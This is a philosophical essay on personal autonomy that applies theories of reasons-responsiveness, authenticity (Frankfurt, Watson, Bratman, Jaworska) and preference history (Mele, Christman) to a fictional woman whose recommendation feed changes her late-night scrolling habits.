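The best-known account of responsiveness to reasons comes from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (1998; online 2012), they hold that a person is responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that is her own and is moderately responsive to reasons. A mechanism is the process that leads to the action, such as deliberation or habit. To test whether it responds to reasons, one imagines the same process operating when she has sufficient reason to do something else.

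Fischer and Ravizza divide responsiveness into receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the ability to act on them. Receptivity has to be regular, which means that a person's judgements about reasons must form a pattern that other people can understand. Suppose a woman would see catching a train at six in the morning as a reason to go to bed early, but would not see catching one at five as a reason. She is right about the six o'clock train, but it is doubtful that she understands why early trains matter. Reactivity need only be weak, which means that there is at least one possible situation in which she would have a sufficient reason to do otherwise and would act on it.

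Fischer and Ravizza require less reactivity (acting on reasons) than receptivity (recognising them), because people often see what they ought to do and don't do it. If responsibility required people to act on most of the reasons they recognised, weakness of will would excuse them. Fischer and Ravizza also think that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that if a mechanism can react to one sufficient reason, it can react to any other.

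Mele found this too generous. *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) reports that he constructed a case in which their theory makes an extreme agoraphobic morally responsible. Such a man might run out of his house if it caught fire, but not go next door for his daughter's wedding. His reaction to the fire would show that he can leave for some reason, yet it seems wrong to infer that he could have left for the wedding. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion from psychopathy, arguing that receptivity and reactivity each divide into at least two systems. If so, how a person reacts to one kind of reason may be poor evidence of how she would react to another.

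A low threshold may suit moral responsibility, where the question is often whether a person is blameworthy at all. It is less useful for judging an influence, because a feed could remove nearly all of someone's reactivity to reasons and still leave her above the threshold. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, extend the theory to explain how people can be more or less responsible, and judging autonomy also requires a measure that comes in degrees.

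### Putting reasons before authenticity

Knutzen's core claim is that, other things being equal, a person is more autonomous the more rational control she has, by which he means responsiveness to reasons. Below some minimum, she is not autonomous at all. Authenticity is secondary for him because, although it gives others a reason to respect her point of view, he thinks it can't explain why they should let her make her own mistakes.

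To show this, Knutzen imagines a precocious seven-year-old who wants to do something dangerous while an adult stranger has the power to stop her. A settled outlook that was truly her own would count for something, but understanding what was at stake would count for much more. He infers that adults have a strong claim to run their own lives because they can recognise reasons and act on them. He compares people who own their values but lack this capacity to blindfolded dart throwers, who can hardly take credit or blame for where the darts land.

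In *Liberation from Self* (1995), Bernard Berofsky connected autonomy with objectivity, a person's clear-sighted engagement with the world, rather than with the inner self. Knutzen cites him among the philosophers who accept that factual information affects autonomy, and argues that anyone who accepts this should accept that failing to recognize reasons affects it too. If a smoker who has never heard of the risks is less autonomous about smoking, then so is a smoker who knows the risks but can't see that they give her any reason to stop. This is a fair challenge to people who count only factual mistakes, but facts are easier to check. An investigator can establish that smoking causes cancer, but has no comparable way to establish how much pleasure is worth a shorter life.

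Knutzen argues that autonomy can depend on responding to reasons without being limited to wise people. The example is Randy, a man in his thirties who plays video games all day although he thinks he ought to do something more valuable. He could do other things and has plenty of good options. Because he has the capacity to respond to reasons, he is a responsible chooser, and other people should generally leave him alone. But he uses that capacity badly, so he falls short of autonomy as an ideal. When reasons don't settle a choice, as when two careers are equally worthwhile, a person may take whichever she likes, and Knutzen counts this freedom as part of autonomy too.

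### Ten reasons to stop scrolling

A fictional example can turn these theories into a test. Hannah reads a recommendation feed in bed and is still scrolling at midnight. The table lists ten changes in her circumstances that would each give her some reason to stop. For each, it compares what she would have done when she joined the feed with what she would do after six months.

| Change in circumstances | When she joined | Six months later |
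|---|---|---|
| The smoke alarm goes off | Stops | Stops |
| Her small son wakes up crying | Stops | Stops |
| Every further minute will cost her a euro | Stops | Stops |
| She has a job interview at eight | Stops | Carries on |
| Her partner asks her to turn off the light | Stops | Carries on |
| A friend rings in distress | Stops | Carries on |
| Her eyes begin to hurt | Stops | Carries on |
| She has already seen most of the posts | Stops | Carries on |
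| She reads that late nights are bad for the heart | Carries on | Carries on |
| A novel she is enjoying lies within reach | Carries on | Carries on |

Hannah's score has fallen from eight out of ten to three. She still responds to some reasons, so she may well be responsible for her scrolling by Fischer and Ravizza's standard. But a job interview or a friend in distress used to stop her, and now only an alarm, a crying child or a bill does. If nothing else has changed, she has less rational control over her scrolling than she had. The alarm may not count in her favour, because fear may have replaced the habit that keeps her scrolling. In that case, we would learn little about the habit from her stopping.

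The score does not show what has gone wrong, so someone would have to ask Hannah about the five cases that changed. If she no longer sees the interview as a reason to sleep, her receptivity is damaged. If she knows she should sleep but carries on in dismay, her reactivity is damaged. Or she may be like Randy, who can stop but chooses not to. If a modest reward would get her to put the phone down, she can probably stop, although Mele's agoraphobic is a reason not to infer too much from one success. Knutzen, following David Brink and Dana Nelkin, distinguishes a person's general competence with reasons from her control in a particular situation. If Hannah would still stop in eight cases out of ten at noon, her general competence is probably intact, and her difficulty is with feeds at midnight.

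She may also have gained reasons to keep scrolling. If she has made friends on the feed who are awake at that hour, scrolling is now worth more to her, and someone who weighed her reasons properly would stop for fewer things. The table contains only reasons to stop, so it can't distinguish this change from a loss of control. A fairer test would include reasons to continue, such as news of a flood in her mother's town, and check whether she responds to those. The feed also may not have caused the drop, since an illness or trouble at work could have had the same effect.

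The score also depends heavily on who chose the ten reasons. Hannah might have scored ten both times if the company that runs the feed had picked ten emergencies, or failed most of the test from the start if a sleep researcher had picked ten minor health tips. A higher score isn't always better, either. When Hannah first joined the feed, she kept scrolling with a novel within reach, and perhaps she was right to, because a good novel is a reason to stop but rarely a decisive one. A tester who counts this as a failure is assuming that the novel was worth more to her than the posts.

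### Whose reasons count

The main objection to these theories is that the judge's own values determine what counts as a reason. People who want odd or unhealthy things will then be judged to lack autonomy, giving others an excuse to overrule them. Knutzen discusses a version of this worry from the philosopher John Christman, who fears that the less competently people make decisions, the less protection from paternalism they would receive.

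One reply is to count only the reasons that the person herself accepts. Hannah would first cross out anything on the list that she didn't regard as a reason, so nobody could mark her down for preferring posts to novels. This protects her from the judge's tastes, but it no longer tests whether she responds to the reasons that actually exist, only whether she follows her own reasoning. JoJo would pass this test because he accepts no reason to be merciful.

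It could also hide the change the judge is looking for. Suppose six months of the feed have altered Hannah's outlook, and she now accepts only four of the ten reasons: the interview and the three that still stop her. By her own standards she responds to three of the four, almost as good as her original eight out of ten, although she now stays up despite most of the reasons that used to send her to bed. The judge could use the list Hannah would have accepted when she joined. That would reveal the change, but it would also give her earlier self authority over her present one, and people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. The judge would do better to ask her about each reason she has crossed out. If she can explain why it no longer matters to her, and would take it seriously again if her circumstances changed, she has probably revised her view and not just lost sight of the reason.

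In his own reply, Knutzen separates a finding of impaired autonomy from permission to interfere. Everyone whose capacity to respond to reasons reaches a threshold has a right to make her own choices, including bad ones, and he sees no need to set the threshold particularly high. Differences above it need not affect that right. He borrows from Ian Carter the idea of "opacity respect", that treating people as equals may require the state not to examine too closely how competent each of them is. Knutzen adds that what autonomy is and who may promote it are separate questions. Hannah might be better off with more autonomy, but it would not follow that the state, or anyone else, may impose it on her.

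The separation is not complete, because Knutzen bases the right against interference largely on the same capacity that he uses to define autonomy. He concedes that if most adults lacked this capacity, it would be hard to object in principle to treating them like children. So a finding that someone had fallen below the threshold would weaken her claim to decide for herself. Hannah is well above the threshold. She looks after a child, prepares for job interviews and could explain what she is doing, so her drop from eight to three on a list does not entitle anyone to confiscate her phone.

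The finding may still be a reason to change the feed. If a regulator makes the company alter its design, Hannah can still scroll until dawn, so the regulator needs less justification than it would to overrule her. But if she likes the feed as it is, even a design change would go against her wishes, and the company could fairly call it paternalistic. The regulator has a stronger case if Hannah complains that she wants to stop and can't.

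## Testing whether a preference is the person's own

If Hannah says that she wants to stop scrolling and can't, she is describing a conflict between two of her own desires: she wants to see the next post, and she wants not to let that desire control her nights. Judging her autonomy by the standard of authenticity requires working out which desire represents her. Counting how many reasons would get her to stop doesn't settle this, because she might keep scrolling despite nearly every reason to stop and still be acting on the desire she wants to act on.

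### Three addicts

Harry Frankfurt built his account of the will on conflicts like this one in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do or have something, such as a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not have first-order ones. He gave the example of a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand them better. The doctor has a second-order desire for the craving, but he doesn't want it to move him to take the drug. If he did, he would have what Frankfurt called a second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to move one to act.

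Frankfurt then compared three addicts, each with a craving too strong to resist. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. When he takes the drug anyway, Frankfurt thinks he can truthfully say that a force other than his own made him do it. The wanton addict may have the same two desires, but he has no preference about which of them moves him. Frankfurt called any creature without second-order volitions a wanton, and included all non-human animals, small children and some adults. A wanton can still be clever at getting what he wants. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and wants the craving to go on moving him.

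Frankfurt argues that the willing addict's will is not free, because the craving would move him whatever he thought of it. But in Frankfurt's view he still takes the drug of his own free will, because the desire behind the act is the one he wants to act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls accounts of this kind coherentist. They require only that a person's motive agree with the attitude that represents her point of view, regardless of where that attitude came from or whether it is sensible.

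By this test, Hannah lacks autonomy about her scrolling if she resembles the unwilling addict, but has it if she is happy with what the feed does to her evenings, even though she now responds to only three reasons out of ten. She may also have no view. Many people scrolling in bed neither want nor reject the desire to keep scrolling. If an interviewer asks Hannah the next morning whether she wanted to want the next post, she may form an opinion to answer him, and he would be wrong to report that opinion as her attitude at midnight.

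### What makes the higher desire one's own

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) raised the objection that most changed Frankfurt's theory. Suppose the unwilling addict wants to abstain mainly to please his mother-in-law, and sometimes wishes he cared less about pleasing her. He has a third-order attitude, a desire about his desire about his craving. If the craving needs a higher desire to make it his own, that higher desire seems to need one too, and there is no obvious place to stop.

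*Autonomy beyond Voluntarism* (2000) separates this regress from the problem of authority. Even if the addict has no desires above the third level, we can still ask why that last desire should count for more than the craving. Frankfurt's critics thought he had no answer. Watson wrote in the introduction to a later collection, *Free Will* (1982), that higher-order desires are "simply further desires" and have no special authority unless the person identifies with them in turn. On this view, Frankfurt had the explanation backwards because he used second-order desires to explain what it is to identify with a desire. A woman who grew up hearing that ambition is unfeminine may want to be rid of her ambition. That wish is higher only in the sense that it is about the ambition, and the ambition may be more truly hers.

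Frankfurt anticipated the regress in 1971. He said that when a person makes a decisive commitment to one of her first-order desires, no further question about higher orders remains. Watson called this arbitrary, because declining to ask a further question doesn't answer it.

*Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) follows the later replies. Frankfurt admitted that his talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure", and in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* he explained it with an analogy. A woman adds up a column of figures and then checks the sum. She could go on checking for ever, but if her results agree and she has no reason to expect a different one, it isn't arbitrary to stop. In the same way, a person can reflect on a desire until she finds no conflict or doubt, and then decide in its favour. Frankfurt thought this decision makes the desire fully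 hers.

This gives her a good reason to stop reflecting, but it does less to solve the problem of authority. When two calculations give the same total, their agreement is evidence that the total is right, and the total would have been the same if she had never added it up. But if deciding is what makes a desire hers, there was no earlier fact for her decision to get right. Decisions can also fail to take hold. A man may decide on New Year's Eve that he is someone who runs before breakfast, and find by February that he isn't.

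In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt conceded that the appeal to decision had not ended the regress, and he replaced it with satisfaction. Satisfaction here is a state of the whole mind rather than a pleasant feeling, and it is "constituted just by the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition". A person who wants to act on a desire, and has no inclination to change that, has identified with it. Since this absence is not itself a desire or decision, it needs no further approval.

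Satisfaction stops the regress, but too many people can pass the test. Peeters thinks the test is too weak and doesn't fit Frankfurt's own view of persons as active. Someone may have no inclination to change because she is exhausted or depressed. Frankfurt tried to exclude people who are merely lethargic by requiring that satisfaction arise from the person's understanding of her own condition. But a depressed woman can understand her condition well and still see no point in changing it.

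### Wanting and valuing

Watson proposed giving up the hierarchy and instead distinguishing what a person wants from what she values, meaning what she judges good or worthwhile. He took the distinction from Plato, who thought that reason has desires of its own. Watson contrasted this with David Hume's view that reason calculates how to satisfy desires but has no part in deciding what is worth wanting. "What she most wants" can then mean either her strongest desire or what she values most, and a person acts unfreely when her desires prevent her from getting what she values most.

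A person can want something without valuing it at all. Watson describes a mother with a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who, while losing badly, wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither sees any value in the act, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. More often, a person values what she wants but wants it more strongly than its value to her justifies.

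Watson also compares two men who give up sex. One sees some value in sex but has decided that celibacy will make his life most fulfilling, so he accepts a loss he thinks is worth it. The other believes that his sexual desires are the work of the devil, so in his view he loses nothing. In practice, this comparison suggests asking Hannah whether she would miss scrolling if the urge vanished tonight.

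Her answer might reveal that she scrolls only for relief. An unsatisfied desire can be so uncomfortable that a person has reason to get rid of it, but Watson points out that a tranquillizer or a cold shower might work just as well as satisfying it. If Hannah opens the feed only to quiet the urge to open it, she doesn't value what she finds there. The judge should still allow that strong appetites can be part of what people value. Watson observes that people value eating partly because they enjoy it, and they wouldn't enjoy it if they never felt hungry.

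Watson's proposal answers the complaint about authority better than Frankfurt's did, since it is easier to see why a person's judgement about what is worthwhile should represent her than why a second desire should. It also brings the test of authenticity closer to rational self-governance, because valuing involves judging. But a person can fully embrace a course of action without judging it best. A surgeon may judge medicine the most worthwhile thing she could do, and still leave it wholeheartedly to play in a mediocre band. Watson accepted this possibility in *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), and agreed that his earlier account had tied valuing too closely to judgement.

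### The father's desire

Frankfurt's word "identify" could mean that a person acknowledges a desire as hers or that she approves of it. If acknowledging it is enough, the unwilling addict passes the test, since he readily admits that the craving is his. If she has to approve of it, nobody acts autonomously when they act on what they see as a fault in themselves. A vain man who buys an expensive coat, knowing that he is vain and thinking less of himself for it, would not count as buying it autonomously.

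Frankfurt (2004) took a position between the two in his Tanner Lectures at Stanford, *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*. He argued that a person makes a desire her own by willingly accepting it, which means consenting to have it and to be influenced by it. She may do so "with a welcoming approval, or in weary resignation". In this sense, the vain man consents to his vanity, while the unwilling addict does not consent to his craving. Frankfurt thought that people normally accept their desires by default, without special effort or reflection.

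Treating weary resignation as acceptance causes a problem. An unwilling addict who gives up the struggle after ten years may come to accept his craving, and it then counts as his own, although the craving has not changed and he thinks no better of it. Any influence that merely persists could gain acceptance this way. Anyone judging whether a preference is the person's own therefore needs to know why the person stopped resisting it. A woman who stops fighting her taste for trashy novels because she has decided there was never much wrong with them is in a different position from one who has lost hope of doing anything about it.

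To show what happens when a person refuses to accept a desire, Frankfurt imagines unexpectedly finding in himself a desire to kill his son. He loves the boy and has always enjoyed their relationship. He recoils from the desire and does all he can to stop it from affecting what he does. Some philosophers hold that every desire gives a person at least a weak reason to satisfy it. Since shooting his son would satisfy this desire, they would have to say that the father has a weak reason to shoot, outweighed by much stronger reasons not to.

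Frankfurt finds that preposterous. He thinks a desire gives a person no reason, only the problem of whether to identify with it or dissociate himself from it. If he identifies with it, satisfying it gets a place in his priorities, perhaps a low one; otherwise it gets none. The father's desire is real, but he does not really want to kill his son, so he has no reason to fire.

The example is persuasive, but perhaps partly because the desire is so horrible. A man from a strict sect might hear music at a wedding and be appalled to find that he wants to dance. If he dissociates himself from the desire as completely as the father does, then on Frankfurt's account he has no reason to dance, not even a weak one. Many people will doubt that, and suspect that the desire to dance is at least as much his own as his horror of it.

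David Velleman generalized this suspicion. Peeters reports that Velleman used the case of Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father but repressed the hatred. Velleman thinks the man fell ill because he tried to cut himself off from one of his own emotions, which is roughly what Frankfurt recommends. In Velleman's view, people who identify with some of their motives are often engaged in a defensive fantasy, mistaking the person they would like to be for the person they are. Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire from consciousness, whereas someone can dissociate himself from a desire while remaining fully aware of it. That is true, but when someone disowns a desire, she reveals what she would like to be, and a judge still needs other evidence before concluding that the desire is not hers.

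### Caring and love

By the time of the lectures, Frankfurt had come to think that even wholehearted acceptance leaves out most of what matters to people. In his example, a man with an idle inclination to flick away a crumb may be willing to act on it, and so does so freely, but he would not mind if the inclination disappeared. When someone cares about something, he wants to go on wanting it. If the desire starts to fade, he regards that as a lapse on his part and tries to revive the desire.

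Caring shows over time, so a judge can look for it without relying much on what a person says about her true self. A woman who cares about her friendship with an old schoolmate will make herself call when she notices that months have gone by. Many people who enjoy their feeds would be indifferent, or relieved, if one day they no longer enjoyed them. Their desire to scroll is more like the desire to flick the crumb, even if they spend hours scrolling.

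For Frankfurt, to love something is to care about its existence and its good for its own sake, in a way that allows no substitute. A person can love another person, a tradition, an ideal or a way of life. Love differs from infatuation, lust, dependency and obsession, and it need not involve any special feeling. It also does not rest on reasons. Children are valuable to their parents because their parents love them, and that love doesn't usually come from noticing how valuable the children are. Frankfurt concluded, against Kant, that love is the source of practical reason's authority.

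People cannot start or stop loving by deciding to, although they can sometimes arrange their lives to make love more or less likely. A person who loves something also cannot help treating its good as a reason to act. Frankfurt calls such constraints volitional necessities. Suppose a mother decides, after long thought, that her baby would be better off with another family, but at the last moment she cannot sign the papers. She is physically able to sign but cannot bring herself to will it.

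Neither the mother nor the unwilling addict can help themselves, so the judge needs a way to tell them apart. Frankfurt's main answer is that the mother does not wish she were able to sign. Her inability is part of what she cares about, and she would feel she had betrayed herself if she overcame it, whereas the addict would be glad to overcome his inability to resist the drug. Frankfurt's definition of love offers a second test. A lover benefits when what she loves flourishes and suffers when it is harmed. Someone who loves chess is likely to care whether the local club survives and whether she plays well, whereas a compulsive gambler wants access to the roulette table and is unlikely to care whether the game itself flourishes.

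*Autonomy beyond Voluntarism* distinguishes two ways of identifying with something, deciding to and caring about it, and argues that deciding depends on caring. If nobody cared about anything, no decision to identify with a desire would be genuine or effective, but people could care about things without ever deciding to. The regress would then end in attachments that a person discovers in herself, which is more plausible than ending it with a decision. This also explains why a desire that serves one of these attachments has more authority than a craving, since she cannot set the attachment aside at will and doesn't want to.

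The words "has no wish to" bring back part of the old problem. They describe an attitude to one's own attachments, and someone could ask what gives that attitude its authority. Frankfurt can reply that not wishing to change is the absence of an attitude, as satisfaction was. But then a person resigned to an obsession may look much like a person who loves. The mother's case is clear because she cares so much about the child, and a judge should look for that kind of concern before calling an inability a volitional necessity.

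### Projects, plans and emotions

Bernard Williams instead placed the core of a person in what he called ground projects, the commitments that give someone a reason to carry on living. A ground project may be a large ambition, such as finishing a cathedral, or something as ordinary as bringing up a family. Williams thought that a person who lost all of them might see no reason to go on. On this view, an influence does most damage when it makes someone drop a ground project or prevents her from pursuing it.

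Frankfurt thought Williams had the explanation backwards. He argued that people usually go on living because they love living, and look for worthwhile projects because they intend to be around and don't want to be bored. Only someone seriously depressed, he thought, needs a project to keep going. Frankfurt is probably right about why most people go on living, but ground projects can still help in judging an influence. A person may love life whatever happens and still have two or three commitments without which she would hardly recognise the life as hers.

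Michael Bratman placed a person's point of view in her plans and policies. Unlike a desire, a plan settles a question in advance, so she can organise other things around it. A woman who plans to train as a nurse can choose courses, save money and turn down a job abroad. Some policies are about a person's own desires, such as a policy of never treating her wish for revenge as a reason for anything. Bratman thought that such policies can express her point of view because they give her life coherence over time. This explains their authority better than the fact that they are one level above her desires.

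Plans are useful to a judge because people often make them before the temptation arrives. If Hannah told her partner in March that she would put the phone away at eleven, that is better evidence of her point of view than anything she says with the phone in her hand. But a person can outgrow a plan. Someone who drops out of law school after a year may have lost control of herself, or she may have realized that the plan was her father's and not her own.

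Frankfurt's hierarchy and Bratman's policies about desires both require a good deal of reflection, which small children and people with advanced dementia may be incapable of. Agnieszka Jaworska argued that they can still care about things. In her account, caring about something means having a stable pattern of emotions about it, such as joy when it does well, fear when it is in danger and grief when it is lost. A person with Alzheimer's disease who can no longer assess her own desires may show this pattern towards her husband or her garden, and Jaworska thinks these attachments are the person's own. If she is right, Frankfurt was wrong to class all small children as wantons.

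Her account lets a judge look at people's emotions when they can't explain themselves or do it badly. The judge has to check what those emotions are about, though. A man who panics when he misplaces his phone and cheers up when he finds it shows fear and relief, but both are about his access to the phone. If he cared about the people he talks to on it, he would also worry about them when it was in his pocket.

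### How observers see a true self

Anyone who applies any of these tests to another person has to interpret mixed evidence about what that person is really like. Psychologists have found that people rely partly on their own values to do this. In three studies reported in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (Newman, Bloom and Knobe, 2014), participants read about other people and rated how far those people's behaviour reflected their true selves. In the first study, participants were more likely to see the true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. The second study replicated this and showed that the result depended on the participants' own morals, so people with different values disagreed about what another person was really like.

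The third study tested whether people tend to find the true self in good conduct because they think the true self consists of considered beliefs, or of feelings. The researchers varied whether a belief or a feeling lay behind the behaviour, and the tendency appeared in both cases. So participants were not consistently applying either a theory like Watson's, which favours judgement, or a romantic one, which favours feeling.

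Watson's example of a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil shows how this could affect a real judgement. Suppose he is attracted to other men and his church condemns it. An observer who sees nothing wrong with homosexuality will tend to say that the attraction is part of the man's real self and that the church has taught him to hate it, while an observer who shares his faith will tend to say that the faith is part of his real self and the attraction is an affliction. Each can find support in a respectable theory of authenticity, and may not notice that he chose the theory to fit his verdict.

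Later work suggests that the habit is widespread. Researchers had already found that people's moral views affect their judgements about whether someone is happy, what he values, whether he has shown weakness of will, and whether he deserves praise or blame. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2015) reports five experiments indicating that a belief in a good true self helps to explain all four effects. This matters for authenticity tests because Watson and Frankfurt would have a judge ask what a person values and whether he was weak-willed.

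In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes and Three Interdependent Cultures*, De Freitas and colleagues (2018) then studied people who might not share the belief. Americans with a low opinion of humanity in general still tended to think that individuals are good deep down. A second study compared participants in the United States with those in Russia, Singapore and Colombia, where people are thought to define themselves more by their relations to others. The effect had the same direction and a similar size in all four countries.

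These experiments make it unsafe for a regulator, a designer or a worried relative to rely on the impression that somebody "isn't herself any more". A person who becomes more selfish, more devout or more right-wing after using a system will strike those who dislike the change as less authentic, while those who welcome it may think she has discovered who she really is. The experiments don't rule out authentic desires, however, and they cover only what observers say about people they have read about. Someone who has known Hannah for years may do better.

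### Keeping the judge's values out

The simplest precaution is to reverse the case. Suppose a man becomes devout after watching religious videos for a year, and his atheist sister says the videos have taken him over. She should imagine that he had been devout and lost his faith after a year of sceptical videos, with the same hours of watching, quarrels at home and enthusiasm for his new views. If she would have called that thinking for himself, she is objecting to religion. She may have good reasons to object, but they aren't evidence about his autonomy.

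An organisation that reviews many cases can also hide the content of the change from some of its reviewers. They would learn, for instance, that a person used to want one thing and now wants another, that she made plans to resist the new desire and broke them four times, and that she says she would be glad to lose it. If they reach a different verdict from colleagues who know the details, those colleagues should be able to say which details influenced them. The influence may be legitimate, since it may be hard to tell, for example, whether a desire is part of a ground project without knowing what the desire is for. Using reviewers with opposed moral and political views is another safeguard, but only if they disagree about the change.

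It also helps to avoid asking anyone, including the user, whether a desire reflects her true self. An observer may answer with his own ideals and, if Velleman is right, the user may answer with hers. The philosophers' accounts suggest narrower questions whose answers a judge can partly check. Would she miss the thing if her desire for it disappeared, and has she ever tried to revive the desire when it faded? What did she plan before the temptation came, and did she drop the plan because she changed her mind or because she gave in? When what she is supposed to care about goes badly, does she mind, or does she mind only when she can't get at it?

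The answers may conflict. Hannah might say that she would miss the feed, but also that she has tried three times to keep it out of the bedroom. Then the judge should report that she is divided, and not assume that the side that wants more sleep is her true self. Even if the answers agree, they describe only how she relates to the preference now. Watson wondered whether there might be nothing wrong with the second-order volitions of the contented citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose rulers condition them from birth. He admitted that his own account was open to the same worry.

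## Testing how the preference was formed

Killmister's *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation* retells a case by Alfred Mele that applies Watson's worry about *Brave New World* to just two people. Ann is a philosopher who developed her devotion to her work over many years. She works very long hours and has hardly any outside interests. Her colleague Beth wants a rounded life, so she limits the time she gives to philosophy. The dean would like Beth to be more like Ann, so he has someone alter Beth's brain without her knowledge. Beth wakes up with Ann's values. She now works all hours, enjoys it, and no longer wants the evenings she used to protect.

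Ann and Beth get the same result on every test of endorsement. Like Ann, Beth wants her love of philosophy to move her, would mind if it faded, and makes plans around it. Both would stop work for the same reasons and ignore the same others. Mele calls them psychological twins. If Ann is autonomous about her devotion to philosophy and Beth is not, the explanation must lie in their pasts, because their present states of mind are alike. A judge then needs a history condition, a requirement on how a preference was formed, as well as requirements on how the person relates to it now.

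The only way to avoid this conclusion is to judge both women the same way. An incompatibilist might say that neither governs herself if causes beyond their control determined their values, while Frankfurt's view implies that both govern themselves.

### Whether origins matter at all

In his Tanner Lectures, Frankfurt rejected Aristotle's idea that people are responsible for their characters because their choices helped to form them. He thought a person takes responsibility for a trait by identifying with it, whether or not she caused herself to have it. For him, "our current effort to define and to manage ourselves" matters, and how we came to be this way does not. He added that a chain of causes operating regardless of our wishes, or even blind chance, could produce the inner harmony that he thought constitutes a free will.

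Elsewhere, in a passage quoted in Mele's *Moral Responsibility* (2025), he also required that a person's desires be fairly well integrated with the rest of her mind. This would disqualify a clumsy manipulator's work, such as a single obsession planted in somebody whose other values all oppose it, but not Beth's new values, which fit together as well as Ann's do.

Frankfurt can defend his verdict on Beth by pointing out that Ann didn't choose her temperament or the teacher who first lent her Plato. If unchosen causes took away Beth's autonomy, they took away Ann's too. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks unchosen causes are bad in themselves, but it doesn't show that all such causes are alike. Ann could have found the book dull, and what she already thought and cared about affected what she made of it. Beth had a settled view of how much of her life philosophy should take up, and the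 dean got rid of it without giving her any chance to defend it.

Frankfurt was also writing about responsibility, and on that subject he may be right about Beth. If she neglects a student's thesis to finish her own book, the student can fairly complain to her and not just to the dean. But a person can be responsible for how she acts on her values even if she didn't govern the change that gave them to her.

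But time may make Beth's new values her own. Suppose that twenty years later she has kept up her devotion through an illness, a marriage and some harsh reviews, and has several times thought seriously about giving it up. It would be strange to keep treating that devotion as the dean's. The relevant history includes what a person has done with a preference since she acquired it.

### Bypassing and upbringing

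In the 1990s, Mele proposed his own test for what he called compulsion*, using the asterisk to mark his special sense of the word. In Killmister's summary, a person's attitude is compelled* if an outside force produced it by bypassing her powers of reflection and judgement, and she is now practically unable to shed it. The attitude is not compelled*, however, if she arranged the bypassing herself, as a smoker might by hiring a hypnotist to make him hate cigarettes, or if she has other attitudes that support it and were not themselves compelled*.

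Beth's new values fail this test, as Mele intended, but so do many values that seem harmless. Killmister imagines a young woman, Julie, whose older partner tells her that he would find her more attractive with larger breasts. She thinks it over and leaves him. Her parents had carefully taught her, before she could assess the idea, that a woman's worth does not depend on her looks, and she can't now shed that belief. She finds it reasonable when she examines it, but her parents also instilled her respect for reasons and evidence before she could judge it. According to Killmister, Mele would have to call Julie non-autonomous simply for using the critical abilities her parents gave her.

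The objection is serious because Mele did count a small child's undeveloped powers of judgement as bypassed. His example was a child whose parents describe hell so vividly that she can never afterwards question God's existence. She and Julie both acquired their convictions before they could reason about them, but they differ on the test Wolf draws from JoJo's childhood, which is whether an upbringing leaves a person able to see when her values are mistaken. Julie can use her respect for evidence to question what her parents taught her, while the other child can't think about whether God exists without dread.

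In his later work on moral responsibility, Mele defends a narrower view. In one thought experiment, manipulators take an exceptionally kind woman who worked hard to become so and give her the values of a ruthless killer overnight. The next morning she acts on them. Mele thinks she is not responsible if her old values had for years ruled out even wanting to do such a thing, if she was responsible for having those values, if she did not consent to the change, and if the new values leave her no real way of acting on the old ones.

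Mele calls this a negative condition, since it requires only that a person lack a certain kind of bad history. He doesn't add a positive condition, which would require everyone to have a good kind of history, because of an imaginary being named Athena, who comes into existence as a fully formed adult. He doesn't know whether such a being is possible, but if she is, she might be responsible for the first thing she does even though she has no past.

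A negative condition is practical for a judge because nobody has to show how she acquired her tastes. But Mele designed his version for sudden and radical transformations, so it would not cover a feed that altered someone's values over eighteen months. He presents his condition as enough to excuse a person, however, and doesn't claim that nothing else could.

### Christman's conditions

John Christman's approach is to let the person assess her own history. His 1991 account of when someone is autonomous about a desire, which Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes in full, has three conditions:

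1. She did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
2. Her lack of resistance did not come about under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection.
3. Her reflection on the process is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Beth fails the test because she would have fought what the dean was doing had she known about it. If he had first sedated her or made her too confused to object, her lack of resistance would not count in her favour. Mele noticed that the wording requires rationality only in reflection on how the desire developed. A man could therefore take up poker after sensible thought, later lose the ability to think sensibly about it, and still satisfy all three conditions. Christman told Mele in correspondence that he also wanted to require minimal rationality in the present.

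Past resistance is an awkward thing to rely on. Suppose a boy fights his mother's efforts to make him love the piano, and at thirty he loves it. He resisted, so by Christman's first condition his love of the piano is not autonomous, which is hard to believe. Christman's revised account, in *The Politics of Persons* (2009), gives a better answer. It covers a person's basic organising values and commitments, and Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes its five conditions:

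1. The person has the social, bodily, emotional and intellectual competence to form effective intentions on the basis of the value.
2. She has a general capacity to reflect critically on the value and on her other basic motives.
3. Suppose she reflected on the value at length, in a variety of conditions, and in the light of an adequate account of how she came to hold it.
4. She would not then be alienated from it, where being alienated means feeling and judging that the value has no place in an acceptable story of her life.
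5. Nothing distorts the reflection that we are imagining.

The pianist passes easily because he knows his mother bribed him with chocolate and finds it funny. The vain man who bought the expensive coat could pass too, because Christman no longer requires people to approve of their own traits. Alienation is a stronger reaction than disapproval, and it includes feeling constrained by the trait and wanting to repudiate it.

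Quante finds it unclear how much alienation it takes to fail Christman's test. Christman sometimes seems to rule out only alienation so severe that a person can't present a reasonably settled sense of herself to other people. Almost everyone would pass that test, including people with serious doubts about their own motives. But if any degree of alienation is enough to fail, the test is about as demanding as the wholehearted endorsement Christman wanted to avoid. Quante would give every account of autonomy a "default-and-challenge" structure, in which people count as autonomous about their attitudes unless somebody has a definite reason to doubt it.

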